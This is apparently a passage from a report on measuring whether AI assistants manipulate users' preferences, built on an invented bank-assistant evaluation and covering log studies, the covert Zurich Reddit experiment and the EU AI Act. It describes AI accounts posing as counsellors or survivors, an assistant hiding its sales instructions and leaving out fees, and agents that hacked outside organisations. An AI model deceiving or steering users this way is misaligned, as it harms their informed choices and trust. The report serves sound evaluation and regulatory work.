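Two shorter experiments by the same researchers suggest one reason. Participants were randomly assigned to spend five minutes describing a recent emotional experience to either an AI system or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. People also found the AI more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. Part of the shift may therefore count as informing, because participants learned what talking to an AI is like,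 but they couldn't learn in five minutes what relying on one for years is like.

Researchers can also study existing users by asking some of them to stop. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people in person, even though 84.4% of participants said they mostly used AI for productivity. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI.

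An evaluator could use the same design to measure preference weights instead of loneliness. The assistant's influence would already have had months or years to build up, which is an advantage. But a preference formed over a year may easily last through two weeks without the assistant, so an unchanged weight wouldn't show that the assistant had no influence. Participants also know that they have given something up, and some may make an extra effort to see friends.

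### What conversation logs can show

Companies already hold records of many real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and elsewhere, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". This takes three forms: the conversation may distort the user's beliefs about reality, the user may hand moral judgements over to the AI, or the user may hand over actions that ought to express their own values, such as writing a message to a partner.

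Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for each form and looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message the AI had written.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
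| Signs of beliefs that had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions that went against the user's values | 0.018% |
| Signs of value judgements that had become distorted | None found |

Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in under 1% of those about software. Even the rarest categories involve many people. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

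These rates are rough. More than 95% of the AI judge's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". False alarms could inflate the rates. If the judge wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, that would produce about 750 false alarms, compared with the roughly 1,100 conversations behind the 0.076% rate.

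The last row of the table matters most for preference change, but finding no cases is weak evidence that there were none. The researchers could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. People whose weights have changed usually approve of the new ones, so they have nothing to report. Even among users who had adopted false beliefs, most kept believing them. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, so satisfaction ratings wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound. Privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, so they couldn't see gradual change in one person.

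Even with longer records, the main difficulty is that we can't observe what a user would have wanted without the assistant. A log might show that a saver asked about the steady fund in January, had thirty conversations with the assistant and moved to the risky fund in June. But the saver might have switched anyway, through natural drift or because a colleague had done well out of the fund. Heavy users may also have been more tempted to switch from the start. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a review of how to study people's use of AI over time, notes that, in general, logs are truer to life than experiments but not designed to establish causes.

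A bank can improve on logs by inviting a random half of its customers to try the assistant. Suppose 50% of invited customers use it, compared with 20% of the rest, and 28% of invited customers choose the risky fund, compared with 25%. The invitation then raised use of the assistant by 30 percentage points and choice of the fund by 3. If the invitation affected choices only by getting people to use the assistant, using it made those extra users 10 percentage points more likely to choose the fund (3 / 30 = 10%). The assumption fails if the invitation itself made customers reconsider their pensions. Surveying some customers from each half would add what the records lack, which is what customers believe and how much weight they give each consideration.

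### Experiments on people who never agreed

Experiments are most realistic when participants don't know about them, but these are also the hardest to defend. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran covert AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They contacted the moderators only after the study ended. When the moderators made the study public, Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

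*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to label the accounts' 1,532 comments. About 43% claimed an identity for their author, such as lawyer, trauma counsellor or survivor, and 65% appealed to personal experience that no AI could have had. About 46% referred to other people's identities. The system behind the accounts had inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, without asking them.

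The labels show which tactics the AI used, but not whether they worked. Forum members can award a "delta" to a comment that changed their view, and the accounts reportedly earned between 6 and 12 each. But some of those people might have changed their minds after reading a human's reply. People who post there have also asked for counterarguments, so they may be unusually open to them. Forum members also questioned whether the researchers could know that they were debating humans and not other bots. Secrecy made the experiment more natural, but it kept the researchers from asking people who they were and what they believed.

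An evaluator can get users' consent and still keep much of the realism. Savers could be given the same general warning about poor advice as in the disclosure test and then use an assistant for several months, during which any wariness might wear off. The most suspicious customers would probably refuse, so the result would apply only to people willing to take part. On a public forum, individual consent isn't enough because other people read the comments too. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future rules may need to include consulting the community.

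Logs raise a similar question, because few people expect researchers to study their chats. Sharma and colleagues worked from automated summaries and did not view any user's data without permission. Other projects ask users to donate their conversations, although people may leave out the ones that embarrass them most. An evaluator could also ask donors to answer the questions about beliefs and weights.

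### Why effects look smaller outside the laboratory

One explanation for the gap between 0.36 and 0.034 is that laboratory studies exaggerate what AI persuasion can do. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. Most experiments guarantee that people receive the message and measure only whether they accept it. In everyday life, both matter:

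average effect = share of people who receive the message × effect on those who do

The share of people who respond to a persuasive chatbot can be very small. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an American campaign whose AI chatbot texted voters before the 2026 midterm elections. Only 1.7% of them responded. If the chatbot had moved each respondent by 0.36 standard deviations, the average effect on all targeted voters would have been 0.006 standard deviations. Simon likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they listen. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations.

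Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements in those elections, yet Democrats outperformed their polls. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because advertisements aren't conversations and many other factors could have hidden a small effect.

The other explanation is that laboratory studies are roughly right about people who are paying attention, but the covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. Besides changing survey answers, conversations with AI systems have led people to sign real petitions and, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, to give real money to charity. People also pay attention willingly when the matter is personal. In the Claude conversations where users left moral judgements to the AI, nearly all of them had asked for its verdict.

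These explanations are compatible, and which one matters more depends on the use. For political campaigns, the difficulty of getting attention seems to be the larger factor. In the saver's case, people open a bank's assistant to ask about their money, so the topic will come up often, and the laboratory effect is probably a better guide to the assistant's influence than 0.034. That effect could still overstate the influence, since a real saver can read the factsheet, talk to their partner and wait a month before signing anything.

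## A worked evaluation and how to read its result

A bank that ran all of these tests on its assistant would probably get conflicting results. All numbers in the example below are invented. The assistant has secret instructions to promote the risky fund, and an evaluator randomly assigns 4,000 savers to four groups of 1,000.

| Group | Share choosing the risky fund |
|---|---|
| Chat about an unrelated topic | 30% |
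| Balanced facts as text | 38% |
| Neutral assistant | 39% |
| Assistant under test | 52% |

Compared with an unrelated chat, the assistant under test raised the share of users choosing the risky fund by 22 percentage points. Balanced facts alone raised it by 8 points, and the neutral assistant raised it by 9. The sales instructions account for the other 13 points.

The 95% margin for the difference between two groups of size n, with shares p and q, is:

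margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

For 52% and 39%, this gives a margin of about 4 points either way, so the true effect of the instructions is probably between 9 and 17 points. The margin is about the same for the 1-point difference, so the evaluator can't tell whether the neutral conversation had any effect that the text didn't.

The 8 points measure the effect of balanced facts, which the assistant under test may not have given savers. We therefore can't conclude that 8 points of its effect came from informing people and 13 from manipulating them. In the transcripts, its claims were as accurate as the neutral assistant's, but it mentioned the risky fund's higher fees in only 15% of conversations, compared with 70% for the neutral assistant.

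### The other tests

Everyone answered the awareness questions and repeated the choice task. The evaluator then randomly chose half of each group for immediate disclosure and interviewed the other half a month later. In the disclosure test, savers read that some assistants in the study had instructions to promote the risky fund, and saw a full list of facts about both funds.

| Test | Assistant under test | Neutral assistant |
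|---|---|---|
| Reported steering | 15% | 12% |
| Chose the risky fund after disclosure | 46%, down from 52% | 37%, down from 39% |
| Average weight on safety (1.00 before the chat) | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Chose the risky fund after a month | 47% | 38% |
| Could give a relevant reason after a month | 16% | 18% |

After the correction for false alarms, the estimated share of savers who noticed the steering is 0.03 / 0.88, or about 3%, and the true share is probably below 7%.

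Disclosure lowered the share choosing the risky fund by 6 points, or 4 after subtracting the neutral group's change. With 500 savers in each half, the true adjusted drop could be from about 0.5 to 7.5 points. Savers who knew about the instructions and had the full facts still differed by 9 points depending on which assistant they had used.

The choice task suggests that one reason is that savers' weights on safety fell further than the neutral group's. If the two had fallen equally, the evaluator's model predicts that 45% of savers would have chosen the risky fund instead of 52%. The extra drop therefore accounts for about 7 of the 13 points, give or take 2.

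After a month, the gap between the two assistants was 9 points, with a margin of 6. Few savers could give a reason for their choice, but this was just as true with the neutral assistant, so it isn't evidence against the one under test.

### The same results under each standard

The evaluator can now go through the standards from the earlier table. Doing so requires one more invented result. Before the first chat, 25% of savers said they would welcome becoming more comfortable with losses.

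| Standard | How the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Fails, because about 3% noticed the steering and the bank kept the instructions secret |
| Faulty mental state | Probably fails, because it kept savers' attention off the fees |
| Carelessness about reasons | Probably fails, though the evaluator should check whether it still recommends the fund when the facts change |
| Too little reflection | Unclear, because nobody asked savers to state the case against their choice |
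| Endorsement on reflection | May pass, because most of the gap remained after disclosure |
| History of the preference | Unknown until savers review their transcripts |
| Covert preference change | May pass, for the same reason as endorsement |
| Full information | Fails for some savers, because only 38% of those who read balanced facts chose the risky fund |
| Wishes about change | Fails for most savers, because only 25% wanted to mind losses less |
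| Incentive and intent | Unknown without records of its training and a test of whether it switches tactics |
| Harm | Fails by savers' old weights and passes by their new ones |

The evaluator has to choose a standard before seeing this table, because a bank that could choose afterward would pick endorsement. The assistant fails all three parts of the standard suggested for it earlier: it left out the fees, hid its instructions, and made savers less cautious when most hadn't wanted that.

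### A rule for combining the tests

The bank also needs to know what caused the shift, because false claims, a hidden sales target and emotional pressure have different remedies. Adding the tests into one score would be a mistake, since a good result on recall could then cancel out a bad one on disclosure. It is better to ask a few questions in order, with cut-offs set before the study:

1. Is the gap between the assistant and the neutral version large enough to matter? Here the bank has set 5 points as the smallest worrying gap. If the range for the gap includes 5 points, the verdict is "cannot tell". If the whole range is below 5 points, the verdict is "informed", provided that the claims were accurate and fairly selected and that savers' weights match the neutral group's.
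2. If the whole range is above 5 points, did more than half of the gap disappear after disclosure, once the neutral group's change is subtracted? If so, the verdict is "deceived", meaning that savers relied on something false or concealed.
3. Did changed weights cause more than half of the gap? If so, the verdict is "preferences changed".
4. If neither is clearly true, the verdict is "mixed", and the evaluator reports the size of each part.

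For the second and third questions, the low end of the range has to be above half the gap, which is 6.5 points here. The disclosure result could be as low as 0.5 points and the weight part as low as 5, both below the threshold, so the verdict on this assistant is "mixed". The sales instructions clearly moved savers, partly by making them care less about safety and partly through what the assistant concealed. These two effects can overlap, because a saver who learns about the sales target may become more cautious again.

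Changing one result at a time shows how much each verdict depends on it:

| Result | Original | Changed to | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the risky fund after talking to the assistant | 52% | 39% | Informed, with conditions |
| Share still choosing it after disclosure | 46% | 39% | Deceived |
| Points caused by changed weights | 7 | 11 | Preferences changed |
| Savers per group | 1,000 | 100 | Cannot tell |

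In the first row, the assistant has no more effect than the neutral version. But if savers who used the assistant still put less weight on safety than the neutral group does, something else must be cancelling out that difference, and the verdict "informed" would be wrong. The assistant would also have to start mentioning the fees.

In the second row, subtracting the neutral group's change removes 11 (range about 7 to 15) of the 13 points. In the third row, the weight part ranges from 9 to 13. With 100 savers per group, the 13-point gap has a margin of error of nearly 14 points, so the assistant might have had no effect.

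A different awareness result wouldn't change the verdict. If only 2% of the neutral group had reported steering, the estimated share who noticed would rise from 3% to 13%. The increase matters under the hidden-influence standard, but it doesn't show whether savers were responding to facts, falsehoods or pressure.

The cut-offs are partly arbitrary. An evaluator who labeled every part clearly above zero would report both "deceived" and "preferences changed" for the original results. That rule is also reasonable, but in a large enough study it would label even very small effects. Whichever rule the evaluator uses, the report should include the size of each part so that readers can apply their own rule.

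### Which savers did the assistant affect?

The group results don't show which savers would have chosen differently. Of the 1,000 people who talked to the assistant, 520 chose the risky fund, and about 390 would have done so after talking to the neutral one. If the assistant discouraged nobody from choosing the fund, it led about 130 people to choose it who otherwise wouldn't have. If we know nothing else about one of the 520, there is then about a 25% chance that they are among those 130.

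But the assistant may also have put some people off. If 50 savers found it pushy and chose the steady fund because of it, the assistant must have won over 180 others to produce the same total. The results fix only the difference:

savers won over − savers put off = 130

In the most extreme case, all 520 buyers chose the fund because of the assistant, and all 390 people who would have chosen it without the assistant decided against it. That is very unlikely, but we can't rule it out from the totals alone. So the chance that the assistant changed a given buyer's choice could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, even ignoring sampling error.

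Knowing what each saver preferred beforehand helps a little. Suppose that among savers who first preferred the steady fund, 38% switched after talking to the assistant and 20% after talking to the neutral one. Then at least 18 of every 38 savers who switched after talking to the assistant, or 47%, did so because of its sales instructions. The evaluator still couldn't tell whether the instructions caused any particular saver to switch.

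Other evidence can be stronger in an individual case. If a transcript shows that the assistant gave a saver a false figure, and the saver repeats it when explaining their choice, the false figure probably contributed to the choice. A changed weight is much harder to establish for one person because the measurements are noisy.

The bank can act on the result without identifying the affected savers. It can remove the sales instructions and let everyone who bought the fund after talking to the assistant switch back without a fee. Some people will get an offer they didn't need, but that does less harm than leaving the others in a fund they wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

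### What European law requires

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulative AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. A company places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
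3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The bank would meet the first condition by offering the assistant to customers. The second doesn't require proof of bad intentions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out. Leaving out the fees could count too, because the guidelines draw on consumer law, under which even accurate information can mislead if a company's presentation distorts it.

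The 13-point gap is good evidence for part of the third condition, since some savers made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. It doesn't show that their ability to make an informed decision was impaired. To show that, the evaluator can point to what savers didn't know. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and the AI system's possible effects on one's own behaviour. The assistant hadn't told most savers about the fees, and hardly any noticed the steering.

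Authorities have to judge the likely effect on an average member of the group the system targets. No percentage decides this, and the guidelines say that the "average consumer" test in consumer law is not statistical. If an assistant tailors its manipulation to each person, authorities can also consider specific individuals. The effect has to be substantial, but it need not have happened yet if there is enough evidence that it is likely, so an experiment is useful evidence but not strictly necessary.

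Significant harm would be the hardest condition to prove for this assistant. The guidelines' example of financial harm is a chatbot that offers fraudulent products, whereas the risky fund is legal and has higher average returns. Authorities are supposed to consider how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. If the fund's fees are 1 percentage point higher, a saver with €50,000 pays an extra €500 a year. For a bank with 500,000 such savers, a 13-point effect would cost customers €32.5 million a year in total. But under the guidelines, the effect on individuals should always be material and significant, so a large total may not be enough. The evaluator should estimate the cost for different kinds of savers, especially those who will soon need the money.

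The invented results would therefore justify an investigation but wouldn't prove a breach. The guidelines also say authorities should interpret the ban narrowly, because it carries the Act's highest fines, which can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The evaluator also has to consider the Act when planning the study. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, and the guidelines specifically allow research into how people respond to deceptive AI. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules. A bank that tested a deliberately manipulative assistant on its customers could therefore break the Act, even if it ran the test to help it comply.

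### Enforcement so far

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. An amendment has since added a ninth prohibition, on AI "nudification" apps, which applies from December 2026. National authorities enforce the bans, and there seems to be no published decision yet that applies Article 5(1)(a) to a chatbot. Spirit Legal's *Class Actions Filed Against TikTok and X in Germany* (2025) announced private lawsuits that rely partly on the AI Act.

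A separate set of rules covers the developers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It counts harmful manipulation among the systemic risks they cover (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). But the first investigations, of OpenAI and Anthropic, concern AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). The information requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Evidence about monitoring could eventually be relevant to manipulation, but these cases won't establish how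 much influence is too much.

### Does the law miss changed preferences?

Article 5(1)(a) refers to distorted behaviour but not distorted preferences. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) argued that this leaves a gap, because an AI system could change what someone wants now and affect what they do only much later, when the connection would be hard to trace. The paper proposed an explicit ban on systems that purposefully and materially distort people's preferences.

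For example, the assistant might lead a saver in March to give less weight to safety, without the saver moving any money. Two years later, the saver inherits €80,000 and puts all of it into the risky fund. An evaluation that recorded only the saver's investment choices in March would miss the change, while the choice task would have detected it.

Franklin and colleagues wrote about a June 2023 draft, but the final text still refers to behaviour. The guidelines narrow this gap by stating that subliminal techniques can affect how people form values and opinions, and that impaired decision-making can include distorted opinions and beliefs. They also say the ban applies regardless of when the harm occurs, as long as it is reasonably likely. A regulator could therefore act in March if it had good evidence that the lower weight would lead to a harmful decision.

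Guidelines don't bind the courts, though, and the ban still requires a decision and significant harm. An assistant that made people greedier or lonelier without leading to such a decision would probably fall outside it. This seems to be a real gap, but if lawmakers simply added "preferences" to the ban, regulators would need a way to tell distortion from ordinary changes of mind. An explicit rule would be easier to defend if it still required an illegitimate technique and a measured effect on users' weights.

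European lawmakers are considering a narrower rule for children. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) describes the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. Providers of AI companions that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The rule would also cover general chatbots. Emotional dependency is much closer to a changed preference than to a single distorted decision. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for harm that may only emerge over time. One-session studies of the saver's assistant have the same difficulty.

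### What model developers have to test

Banks often buy their models from developers, who have duties of their own. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers covered by the code's safety chapter must always assess.

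The code's Safety and Security chapter doesn't set a threshold, in points, at which persuasion becomes unacceptable. It describes what makes an evaluation rigorous, such as large enough samples, adequate statistical power, control of other possible causes, and checks on whether the people labelling the data agree. Developers should also document how the test differs from real use. The invented evaluation would do fairly well on the criteria for rigor, but the developer would have to report that savers knew they were in a study.

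The chapter defines deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. By this definition, leaving out the fees is deceptive only if savers end up with false beliefs about them. The evaluator should therefore ask savers what they think each fund charges, instead of relying on how often the assistant mentioned the fees.

Developers also set their own definitions. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind define harmful manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. They distinguish process harm, which any such attempt causes, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. An assistant that shamed every saver without changing their choices would still cause process harm, but the EU ban would not cover it unless significant harm was likely.

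DeepMind's researchers measured outcomes that fall short of the Act's "significant harm" because it would be unethical to cause serious harm in an experiment. An ethical experiment on the saver's assistant can likewise show how much the assistant influences people, but the bank or regulator has to estimate the harm from other evidence, such as the funds' fees, savers' circumstances and records of what happened to customers who switched.
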